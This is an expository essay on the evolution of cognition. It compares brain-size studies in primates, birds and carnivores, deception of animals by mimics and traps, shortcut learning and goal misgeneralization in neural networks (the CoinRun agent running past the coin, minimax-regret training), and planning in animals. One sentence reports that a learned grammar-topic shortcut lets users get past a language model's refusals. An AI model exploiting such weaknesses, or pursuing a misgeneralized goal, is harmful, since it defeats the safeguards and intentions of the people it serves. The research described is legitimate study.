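A comparative study needs a measure of cognition, a measure of complexity and a correction for shared ancestry. The usual measure of cognition is brain size, but large animals have large brains whatever they do with them. Researchers therefore fit a line to the logarithms of brain mass $B$ and body mass $M$:

$$\log B = a + b \log M + e$$

The leftover term $e$ is a species' relative brain size. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives a slope $b$ of 0.594 for 2,062 species of birds, so a bird ten times as heavy as another should have a brain about 3.9 times as heavy. If the smaller bird's brain has exactly the mass predicted for its body and the larger bird's brain is 5 times as heavy, the larger bird's brain is 27% heavier than predicted.

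Researchers usually measure social complexity by group size. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs of animals, and a group of 50 contains 1,225, so an animal that keeps track of who is allied with whom has far more to remember in the larger group. Researchers measure ecological complexity by the type or variety of food, the size of the home range, or how much the climate varies.

The correction for ancestry is necessary because related species are not independent evidence. Suppose ten monkey species have large brains and large groups, and ten others have small brains and small groups. If all ten large-brained species inherited both traits from one ancestor, the two traits may have evolved together only once, perhaps by coincidence. Phylogenetic methods use the family tree to estimate how similar species should be because of shared ancestry, then test whether the two traits still vary together after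 accounting for that similarity.

Researchers need another measure of cognition for species without brains. Lyon uses the number of signaling proteins in bacteria, but warns that a higher number doesn't always mean more complex behavior. A bacterium with a large genome may have more proteins of most kinds, just as a large mammal has more brain tissue.

### Group size and fruit in primates

The social hypothesis owes much of its influence to Robin Dunbar, who criticized Godfrey-Smith's book for neglecting it. In the early 1990s, Dunbar compared average group size $N$ in 36 genera of primates with the neocortex ratio $C$, which is the volume of the neocortex (the outer layer of the mammalian brain) divided by the volume of the rest. He obtained

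$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389 \log_{10} C$$

The human ratio of about 4.1 gives a predicted group size of about 148 people. The correlation across genera was strong, but the line is so steep that a 10% error in the human ratio changes the prediction by 38%.

Older studies of primate brains used at most 43 species, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big* (2017). DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, used more than 140 species, newer family trees and several measures of social life. After they corrected for body size and ancestry, diet predicted brain size and the social measures did not. Fruit eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf eaters, according to WGBH's *What gave some primates bigger brains* (2017). DeCasien had set out to study mating and social systems, and she describes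 the result as a surprise in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*.

WGBH illustrates the role of food with spider monkeys and howler monkeys, which both live in South American rain forests in groups of about ten. Howlers eat leaves, while spider monkeys, which have larger brains, set out in small parties after sunrise to look for ripe fruit. But group size is a crude measure of social complexity, because a spider monkey that keeps leaving and rejoining its companions may have a more complicated social life than a howler that sits among the same companions all day.

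If group size is a poor measure of social complexity, a statistical analysis can give diet credit for the effects of social life. Suppose that social complexity alone causes brains to grow and correlates at 0.6 with both brain size and fruit eating. Fruit eating has no effect of its own, so it correlates with brain size at $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. If group size correlates with true social complexity at only 0.5, it will correlate at 0.3 with both brain size and fruit eating. A regression on diet and group size together then gives diet a weight of

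$$\frac{0.36 - 0.3 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.30$$

and group size a weight of about 0.21. Diet appears to be the better predictor even though, in this example, it does nothing. DeCasien and colleagues used several social measures, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Even if diet is the cause, the result has more than one explanation. Fruit eaters may need larger brains to remember where and when trees bear fruit, or to extract food. But DeCasien and colleagues mention that a better diet may instead overcome metabolic constraints on brain size. In that case, fruit would supply the energy for a large brain without creating a need for one, and the correlation would not be evidence that a complex food supply favored cognition.

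### Results that depend on the dataset

Powell and colleagues also reexamined primate brains in 2017, using two large datasets. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that they found brain size was associated with home range, diet and the time of day when a species is active, but not with group size. This agrees with DeCasien and colleagues, but Powell and colleagues' results differed between the two datasets, even with the same species and variables.

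Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, looked for the same problem in more than 1,000 bird species and found that estimates of brain and body size for the same species differed substantially between datasets. Relative brain size is the difference between a species' measured brain size and the size predicted from its body, so an error in either measurement changes it. If a bird's recorded body mass is 20% too high, a slope of 0.594 makes its brain seem about 10% too small for its body. That is a large error next to the 25% difference between fruit-eating and leaf-eating primates, though random errors should partly cancel out over many species.

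The choice of brain measure may matter even more. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses of primate brain evolution. Social life and cooperation were associated with absolute brain volume and the size of the neocortex, while diet was associated with relative brain size. So researchers who use relative brain size will tend to find support for the ecological hypothesis, and those who use the neocortex will tend to find support for the social one. Absolute size makes sense as a measure if a larger brain can do more computing whatever the size of the body, but some of a large animal's extra brain tissue may only control its extra muscle and skin, which is a reason to correct for body size.

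More recent analyses have usually found some support for both hypotheses. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reached the conclusion in its title using methods that estimate adaptation and ancestry together. In *Why big brains*, every best-fitting model for primates included some measure of diet, and two measures of social life were also associated with whole-brain size. In carnivores, only ecology seemed to matter.

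These correlations don't show which trait came first. Large brains may allow animals to live in large groups, rather than large groups favoring large brains. Path analysis can sometimes help, because different causal orders imply different patterns of correlation. If eating fruit leads to larger brains, and larger brains lead to larger groups, then fruit eaters should not have larger groups than leaf eaters with brains of the same size. If eating fruit leads to larger groups first, and these favor larger brains, then fruit eaters should not have larger brains than leaf eaters in groups of the same size. Shultz and Dunbar used this method and found that the neocortex predicts group size. That order fits Dunbar's long-standing argument that the neocortex limits how many relationships a primate can manage. But path analysis can compare only causes that researchers have measured, and *Why are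 there so many explanations for primate brain evolution* acknowledges that virtually all studies in this field rely on correlations.

### Testing what animals can do

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving different species the same task. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes how MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched a person move it. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall.

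Species with larger brains in absolute terms did better on the tasks. So did species with more varied diets, especially among primates, but group size did not predict success. This seems to support the ecological hypothesis, though it is less clear that the tasks measure a general ability. A later study, *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that these birds match great apes despite having much smaller brains. One explanation is that bird brains have more neurons for their size. *Bird brains* describes counts in which songbirds and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass. If the number of neurons is what matters, brain size is a poor basis for comparing distantly related groups.

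*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyzed results from the task with the moved food and reached a different conclusion. Only monkeys and apes scored above chance, and the link between brain size and performance held in that group but not among other mammals. A pattern across all 36 species would then come mostly from monkeys and apes. But the statistics for birds seem to come from only three species, too few to show that birds in general lack the ability.

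The cylinder task may not require restraint, because an animal that has learned to go to the end of an opaque cylinder may just repeat the movement when the cylinder is transparent. Parrots are among the best animals at refusing a small reward now for a larger one later, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether the cylinder task measures restraint badly. The link with diet can even reverse within a single species. In the pheasants described in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, the poorest performers had the broadest diets.

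Carnivores are useful for testing the social hypothesis because some species live alone and others live in large groups. Researchers took steel puzzle boxes to nine North American zoos and gave them to 140 animals from 39 species. Each animal could slide a bolt to reach its favorite food inside. Of the 140 animals, 49 succeeded, including 9 of 13 bears and none of 5 mongooses. Species with large brains for their body size did better, and the animals that succeeded got faster with practice, so luck and brute force don't fully explain the result. Group size made no difference. Banded mongooses, which live in groups of about 24, did no better than black bears, which live alone.

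This is evidence against the idea that social life produces general intelligence, at least in carnivores. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that social life improves social skills, because sliding a bolt doesn't test how well an animal deals with allies. The researchers also tested only one to nine animals per species. *Big Cat Coalitions* points out that such broad comparisons can hide differences within a family, and cites a similar test in which lions, the social cats, did better than leopards and tigers.

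Comparisons of close relatives suggest that food and social life may improve different abilities. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds* describes research on North American members of the crow family. Clark's nutcrackers, which depend on stored food, typically do best on spatial tasks, while the highly social pinyon jays do better on tasks that resemble social problems. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports that songbird species known for inventing new feeding techniques were better at solving problems in captivity, but species known only for trying new foods were not. A varied diet may therefore not require much problem-solving if the animal can eat each new food using techniques it already has.

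### Magpies in larger groups

Comparing animals within a species removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, tested 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds. The birds had to reach into a transparent cylinder, learn which of two shades of blue marked a piece of cheese, learn the opposite rule a day later, and remember which of eight wells contained food. Ashton and colleagues skipped the training with an opaque cylinder so that the birds would not simply repeat movements they had learned there.

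Birds in larger groups did better on all four tasks. Birds that did well on one task also tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying score accounted for about 65% of the variation. Young birds' performance was not linked to group size 100 days after they left the nest, but it was strongly linked at 200 and 300 days. Among 22 females, those with higher scores raised more young to independence, whatever the size of their group.

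The birds rarely if ever change groups, so clever birds are unlikely to have joined larger ones. More than 82% of chicks have fathers from outside the group, which makes large genetic differences between groups unlikely too. Group life itself is therefore a plausible cause, but the evidence is limited. All the birds in a group share its size, so there are only 14 independent cases of group size, fewer than the number of birds, and one good territory could influence several birds at once. The tests included only 15 young birds at 200 days and 10 at 300 days.

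Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living*, asks whether the shared factor might be motivation rather than cognition. A bird that competes with eleven others for food may be more eager for the cheese reward. But a more eager bird should be more likely to peck at the transparent cylinder, and Ashton and colleagues found that birds in larger groups didn't spend more time on the tasks.

Later research on the same population examined which aspects of group life matter. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* reports that the number of birds a fledgling responded to, and the number that were aggressive toward it, predicted its performance better than group size did. This time, group size mattered at 300 days but not at 200. In *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, birds that often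 received aggression learned faster, while those in conflict with more members of their group learned more slowly. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* reports that contact with birds from other groups made no difference. So more company probably does not simply produce more intelligence, even if some kinds of company help.

Smulders also distinguishes two claims. A magpie may become cleverer during its life by living in a large group, or large groups may favor cleverer magpies over many generations. The tests of young birds support the first claim. The environmental complexity thesis is about the second claim. The best evidence for that claim is that high-scoring females raised more young. However, Niemelä and colleagues describe great tits that were good problem-solvers and laid more eggs than other great tits but raised no more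 chicks, because they were quicker to desert a disturbed nest. In one free-ranging primate population, *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness* found no link between brain volume and reproductive success.

### Unfamiliar and variable habitats

People have released birds in places where their species had never lived, which provides a natural test of the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Sol and colleagues (2005) examined records of more than 600 introductions and found that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they were more inventive. Reverse causation is much less of a problem here, because the species' brain sizes predated the introductions. But people didn't choose the species at random, and an advantage in new places doesn't prove that large brains evolved because of that advantage.

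Not all birds in variable habitats have large brains, which complicates the idea that such habitats favor them. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* found two groups of birds in places with extreme and unpredictable winters. Some have large brains and can find food in new ways. Others have small brains but large bodies, eat food that is plentiful but hard to digest, and produce many young. They can withstand a bad winter or replace their losses after it, without having to work out what to do.

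Averaging over both groups would hide the pattern and might wrongly suggest that variable habitats have no effect on brains. In the second group, a large body and a gut that can digest tough food reduce the benefit of a flexible response, as the burrow did in the earlier example.

### Human brains in a changing climate

Brain growth in the human lineage is one of the hardest cases to explain. Brains about tripled in size while bodies roughly doubled in weight, which suggests that our ancestors reproduced more and more slowly. Over the same period, their environments became more varied, which should favor fast breeders according to life-history theory, the study of how organisms divide their resources between growth and reproduction.

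The environmental complexity thesis offers an explanation for why slow breeders depend more on changing their behavior within a lifetime. If a habitat changes over a century, mice have hundreds of generations to adapt by natural selection, but humans have about four. Tools and other material culture let slow breeders change their behavior further, and people can pass these on faster than genes.

The paleoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed a more specific mechanism, variability selection. He argued that repeated swings in climate favored human ancestors who could live in many habitats over those best suited to one, such as the savanna. Suppose a specialist leaves 2 offspring in a wet period and 0.4 in a dry one, while a generalist leaves 1.2 in both. Their averages are equal, but over one wet and one dry generation the specialist's lineage shrinks to $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ times its original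 size, while the generalist's grows to $1.2 \times 1.2 = 1.44$ times.

The calculation doesn't show that the versatile ancestor was clever, because conservative bet-hedging with a fixed, middling trait would do just as well. Learning also has no special advantage when change is slow, since a wet period of 10,000 years gives natural selection about 400 human generations to fit the population to it. Variability selection is most convincing if the swings were sometimes too fast for genes to follow, or if lineages that had specialized in one climate tended to die out in the next.

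The fossil record alone can't show whether climatic variability drove the increase in human brain size, because human evolution is a single case. Both increased over the past few million years, and any two things that increase over the same period will correlate.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018) used a mathematical model to try to get beyond correlation. Individuals in the model divide their energy among brain, body and reproduction as they grow, and the brain produces skills that help them obtain more energy. The researchers varied the challenges these skills had to meet and calculated which adult brain and body sizes would evolve. The predicted sizes matched those of modern humans when 60% of the challenges were ecological ones that individuals faced alone, 30% were ecological ones that they faced together, and 10% were competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which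 is central to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, was unimportant. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, since individuals could rely on the skills of others.

This result is causal only within the model. The model has to assume how skills turn into energy, which nobody can measure in extinct ancestors, and a different assumption might change the percentages. Culture could also play a large role. In the model, such large brains evolved only if skills kept improving with brain size, and learning from other people is one way that could happen. An ecological challenge may therefore favor large brains only in animals with a rich social life.

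### Rivals or parts of one thesis

The social and ecological hypotheses are competing explanations of what drove brain growth in a particular lineage. But an animal's companions are as much a part of its environment as fruit trees are, so as claims about the function of cognition, both hypotheses are part of Godfrey-Smith's thesis. That thesis could be true whether fruit or companions mattered more in primates.

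The metabolic explanation of the fruit result is the exception. If fruit eaters have larger brains only because fruit provides enough energy to support them, diet explains what limited brain growth, and something else must explain why larger brains were useful. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, combines the hypotheses in roughly this way. He finds that brain size increased in primates that came to rely mainly on large groups, rather than large bodies, for defense against predators, but that brains could grow significantly only in species that ate more fruit. In his account, large brains were useful for living in these groups, and fruit made them possible. He thinks our own ancestors followed a similar path.

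This would explain why both diet and social life keep appearing in the results, and why their apparent importance changes with the measure of brain size. But it is still an interpretation of correlations, and Dunbar has defended the social hypothesis for more than thirty years. To test this explanation directly against the alternatives, researchers would need better measures of brains, of the complexity each species actually faces, and of how reliable its cues are. A troop of 50 monkeys with fixed ranks may be easier to live in than a troop of 10 whose alliances change every week, and a diet of fruit is demanding only if the trees are hard to find.

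## How single-cue control is fooled in animals and neural networks

Comparisons between species rarely show which cues an animal uses, because in nature a cue and what it indicates usually occur together. A male firefly that flies toward a certain flash usually finds a female there, so he could be following either the flash or the female. To find out which, we have to separate them. If he also flies toward the flash when a predator produces it, he is following the flash.

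Predators and parasites often separate cues from what they normally indicate, and human-made objects sometimes do so by accident. Researchers can do the same deliberately to test neural networks. An animal or network that passes one such test could still be fooled, because it may rely on another cue that the test left in place.

### Copied flashes and copied scents

Predatory females of the firefly genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of males of other species by imitating the replies of those species' females, and they eat the males that come close enough. Females of some *Photuris* species change their reply depending on the male's species. The imitation only has to match the parts of the signal that males use to judge it.

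Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, measured how well hunting females lure males of a prey species in a Mexican forest. In 83 of 92 observations, the female exchanged signals with at least one male. Females that exchanged more signals also had more males come within 5 centimeters, about the distance at which the females attack. But only 9 observations ended in a capture.

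The males' behavior may explain why so few died. A male courting a female of his own species flies toward her, lands nearby and walks the rest of the way. Near a hunter, males often hovered within a meter for several minutes without coming closer, and some dropped out of reach when she attacked. The males may have a second cue, such as the hunter's larger size, which she partly hides by pressing her lantern against the surface she sits on. Or they may need more evidence from the flash before they approach. In Turner and colleagues' model, a second cue would be a better sensor, and needing more evidence would be a stricter threshold. The field observations can't distinguish the two. We also don't know how closely the hunters' signals match those of the prey's own females. An earlier study of the same two species, *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus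 palaciosi*, did not compare them.

Approaching every answering flash may still be a male firefly's best policy. Suppose that a male who dies loses five future matings, and that one approach in ten to a predator kills him. The one-in-ten figure is probably an overestimate, since several males usually approached each predator. If five answers in six come from real females, he gains on average 0.83 matings per answer and loses 0.08 to predators. Using a second cue that removed all the danger would still leave him worse off if it made him miss more than one real female in ten.

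Bolas spiders, which catch moths with a sticky ball on a thread, copy the sex pheromone of female bristly cutworm moths. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* reports that they release many of the pheromone's chemicals in similar proportions. They change the mixture during the night to attract a different species, and about 90% of the moths they catch are males of the species they are imitating. *The evolution of prey-attraction strategies in spiders* describes jumping spiders that copy the vibrations of trapped prey by shaking another spider's web, then attack the web's owner.

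It is less clear whether moths have evolved a defense. Some evidence suggests that male codling moths expect to find a whole female at the end of a scent trail, so scent may not be their only cue. But a male can check for her only when he is already near enough for the spider to strike, so this would be little defense.

### Cuckoo eggs

Reed warblers do use additional cues, but how much depends on how common cuckoos are. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, put painted model eggs into nests at Wicken Fen in England. The share of nests there with a cuckoo egg fell from 24% in 1985 to 1% in 2012. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 eggs that looked clearly foreign in 1985 and 1986, and 11 of 59 in 2012.

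Warblers seldom rejected model eggs that resembled their own, but in the 1980s they did so more often when they had a second cue, the sight of a cuckoo. They rejected 1 of 25 such eggs when they had seen no cuckoo, and 9 of 23 after researchers displayed a model cuckoo at the nest. By 2012 the model cuckoo no longer made a detectable difference, and the warblers rejected 1 of 14.

Rejecting eggs is risky, which helps explain why the warblers stopped. In 8 of 17 ejections in the 1980s, at least one of the warblers' own eggs was also damaged or missing. Suppose a warbler's test detects 60% of cuckoo eggs and raises a false alarm at 2% of nests without one. If 24% of nests contain a cuckoo egg, about 90% of alarms are correct. If only 1% do, about 23% of alarms are correct, so an alarm becomes a poor reason to throw out an egg. Thorogood and Davies suggest that selection has made the defense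 itself flexible, because even one short-lived warbler can face very different levels of risk of parasitism.

*Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* describes how great reed warblers, a related species, compare an egg with an internal template, reject the odd one out in a clutch, or become stricter after seeing a cuckoo. Even so, they reject only about a third of real cuckoo eggs on average, and inexperienced birds accept foreign eggs.

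Checking more cues doesn't help an animal detect a copy that matches on all of them. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* (Yan, Wang and Liang, 2025) reports that Oriental reed warblers rejected most eggs that matched their own badly or not at all, but accepted every egg from another female of their species. Cuckoo eggs don't seem to match that closely, since *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* reports that the species rejects some cuckoo eggs that are very good copies.

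### Beetles on bottles, mayflies on roads

Animals can be fooled by objects that nobody made to deceive them. In 1983 Gwynne and Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose color and shiny, bumpy glass resemble a female's wing covers. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarized light it reflects. Dry asphalt also reflects horizontally polarized light, and Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics reported in 1998 that mayflies lay their eggs on roads.

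Biologists call these cases evolutionary traps: the environment changes quickly, and animals keep responding to a cue that no longer indicates what it did for their ancestors. A mayfly that also checked for wetness would avoid the road, but selection has had little time to produce one. If most shiny surfaces within its range are still water, the check might not be worth the time, since an adult has only hours or days to breed.

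### Shortcuts in neural networks

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped many neural network failures under the name shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but relies on a cue other than the intended feature. In a standard example, a network learns to recognize cows from photographs in which most of them stand on grass, then fails to recognize one on a beach. Grass, like the mayfly's cue, was reliable in the environment that shaped the response.

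Much larger models also learn shortcuts. Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models can associate a grammatical pattern with a topic, so they may answer a nonsensical question as if it were a sensible one with the same grammar. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from medical questions and found that leading models that accept both images and text often still chose the right answer. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

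When a network only labels pictures, it can be hard to tell whether an error means it lacks an ability or has learned the wrong target. The difference is easier to see in an agent that acts, because it can fail by acting incompetently or by skillfully going to the wrong place. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen.

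Training lasted 200 million steps and used 100,000 procedurally generated levels. A program built each level from a set of parameters, so the layouts varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin had some influence, though, because the agent missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

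"Run to the end" could mean going right or going to the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable to separate the two. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. From the same training, a second part of the system, which estimates future reward, had learned a different shortcut that also didn't rely on the coin. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

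Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. In a replication, Shah and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and it learned to find them in the rest of the level too.

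Two percent isn't a general threshold. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner. The agent kept using the corner as a cue until the region was quite large, probably because an agent that goes to the corner first loses little when the cheese is a short distance away.

The agent may not need rewards on the new levels. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent learned the right goal by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, without any information about reward there. The coin still had to be away from the end of those levels.

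These results fit the environmental complexity thesis well if we count heterogeneity correctly. The positions of gaps and enemies varied and called for different responses, and the agent learned to handle them flexibly. The coin's position didn't vary, so the agent didn't need to track it. The agent had flexible control over how it crossed a level but close to single-cue control over where it was going.

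### Searching for the levels that expose a shortcut

The designer of CoinRun could move the coin because the problem was obvious once someone had noticed it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance. It depends on regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets on a level than the best possible agent would:

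$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of acting, $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected total reward.

Ordinary training optimizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the total reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of levels. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best. If training can stop at any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at the agent that always runs to the corner. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that never finds it there but scores 1 on every other level still averages at least 0.99.

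In minimax-regret training, an adversary selects the levels on which the agent has the most regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. An agent that ignores the cheese is therefore trained almost entirely on levels where ignoring it is a mistake. An ideal agent that can see the whole level has no regret on any level. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it encounters after training.

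That guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the right levels and that the reward is correct on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical versions of the method in three grid-world games, varying the share of levels that separated the intended goal from the shortcut. With ordinary training, agents followed the shortcut until this share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The most capable adversary could edit levels and calculate exactly how well an ideal agent would do. Agents trained with it learned the intended goal in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated that goal from the shortcut.

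If the training levels included none of the kind needed, an adversary that could only repeat or slightly edit them could not find one. It succeeded when its edits could create one.

The method could also do worse than ordinary training. In one game, agents collected keys to open chests. Training levels usually had many chests and few keys, but the levels that mattered had the reverse, and agents seldom did well on them by chance. One version of the adversary estimated the best possible reward from the agent's highest reward so far, so it underestimated the agent's regret on those levels. This is a serious limitation because the best possible reward is harder to calculate for real tasks than for a small maze.

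### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent may still have goals from an earlier stage of training even if the last stage separates cue from target. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a small maze, then retrained many of them on a second object. They tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first.

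The agents had no training in how to choose between these pairs, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted scores to some of an agent's choices, and these scores predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the others, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict from a single experiment which cue an agent will adopt.

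The order of training also mattered. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another color still pursued blue things and diamonds. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's other feature. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking", and Brown and Young's model of their agents resembles a standard model of animal conditioning.

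In a simplified version of the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross then starts at 0.5, and red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally. Red ends at 0.75 and cross at 0.25, whereas training on the red cross alone would have given cross 0.5.

In the model, adding a second object can also stop the agent from relying on a shortcut. Suppose the maze contains a red cross, which is the goal, and a red ring, which gives no reward. If the agent reaches the cross 50% of the time, the ring 40% and neither 10%, the next update changes the values of cross, red and ring in the proportions 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4. Red gains little because it no longer distinguishes the goal from the other object.

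By contrast, agents trained on a greater variety of goals, with more colors and shapes, pursued more kinds of objects in the tests but were no more selective. These were small agents in a toy maze, each trained only once, and the order of training explained only a small part of the differences between them. Brown and Young studied the question because large language models also go through several stages of training.

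### Accidents and adversaries

The CoinRun agent is more like a mayfly on a road than a firefly deceived by a predator. The level generator placed the coin at the end, and this placement didn't change in response to the agent's reliance on it, whereas mimics can evolve in response to the animals they deceive.

The two cases also differ in when the loss occurs. Male fireflies that trust a copied flash die in the same environment that selects their descendants, so selection can favor more careful males. Ignoring the coin did not lower the CoinRun agent's reward during training, so training had no error to correct. By the time the mistake mattered, the agent's weights no longer changed.

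Minimax regret makes the error occur during training by pitting the agent against an adversary that, like a mimic, exploits whatever the agent relies on. Mimicry stops working if it becomes too common, but the adversary can fill all of training with levels that defeat the shortcut.

People can also later exploit a shortcut that a model learned by accident. Shaib and colleagues found that the link between grammar and subject could help a user get past a model's refusals. Once people know of such a weakness, they can search for inputs that trigger it, which makes the model's environment hostile in Sterelny's sense.

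Whether an enemy or an engineer changes the environment, the change has to separate the cue from the target. Another 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would have given the agent new gaps to jump and new enemies to avoid, but no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the first 100,000 levels would have given the agent 2,000 levels in which the coin and the end could be in different places.

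## Evidence of planning in animals and in trained networks

Even an agent that ran to the coin wherever it was placed might not be planning. It could have learned which button to press for each arrangement of pixels, without representing anything beyond the next jump. Moving the coin tests which goal an agent pursues, but researchers need other tests to find out whether it plans.

One useful sign is that an animal or a network uses stored information to guide an action it never learned to connect with that information, which is evidence of decoupled representation. Another is that it evaluates several options before carrying out any of them, as a Popperian creature does in Dennett's scheme. An animal can show one sign without the other. For example, a rat that remembers where food is may set off toward it from a new starting point without comparing routes.

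### What animals do with what they remember

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze once a day. Rats that found food at the end made steadily fewer wrong turns, while rats that found none improved little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as those that had found food every day. They had learned the layout before they had any use for it, which psychologists call latent learning. This result meets Papineau's test, because the same knowledge led to different behavior once the rats wanted something at the end, but it doesn't show that the rats compared routes.

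Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) let scrub-jays, which store food and return for it later, hide peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. Jays prefer worms to peanuts, but only when the worms are fresh. After 4 hours, they searched mainly where they had hidden worms. After 124 hours, jays that had learned that worms decay searched mainly for peanuts, while jays that had only ever recovered fresh worms still searched for worms. The researchers had removed the food, so the birds couldn't smell it. The jays therefore remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago, and they used this memory differently depending on whether they had learned that worms decay.

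In an experiment by Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007), jays spent some mornings in a room with breakfast and others in a room without it. One evening, the researchers gave them nuts that they could, for the first time, hide in either room. The jays hid more nuts in the room where they had gone without breakfast. When one room had always offered peanuts and the other dog kibble, they hid more of each food in the room that lacked it. Hiding food in these rooms had never benefited the jays, so they can't have been repeating an action that had worked there. But jays might inherit a tendency to hide food in places they associate with hunger, or to spread each kind of food evenly, and neither tendency requires them to imagine the next morning.

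Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let the apes choose among several objects before the apes left the room. The apes often took a suitable tool and brought it back an hour later, and in some tests the next morning. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) found that ravens would choose a stone that opened a box of food, or a token that they could exchange for food, up to 17 hours before they could use it. Ravens don't habitually use tools in the wild, so they probably have no specialized instinct for saving them.

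Associative learning may explain both results more simply than planning does. Suppose a raven uses the stone ten times to get food worth 10, and each use moves the stone's learned value, initially 0, a fifth of the way toward 10. The stone is then worth about 8.9. A raven that takes whichever object has the highest value will choose the stone over objects that never led to food, and over a treat worth 3, whether or not it expects to see the box again. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the ape and raven experiments with a model of associative learning and concluded that such learning might fully explain the results.

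The same doubt applies to apes that keep an object and later trade it for food. *Great apes can defer exchange* acknowledges that an ape may choose the object because it has so often led to food, and may have separately learned to hand it over. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* describes another criticism of the tool-saving experiments, that the apes often lost their tools and neither secured them nor hid them from competitors. But apes do sometimes prepare tools in advance, as when wild orangutans make short tools before they enter a certain kind of tree to extract seeds from its fruit. Because the tool is new, an object's past value can't fully explain this, but an orangutan could have learned the whole routine by trial and error.

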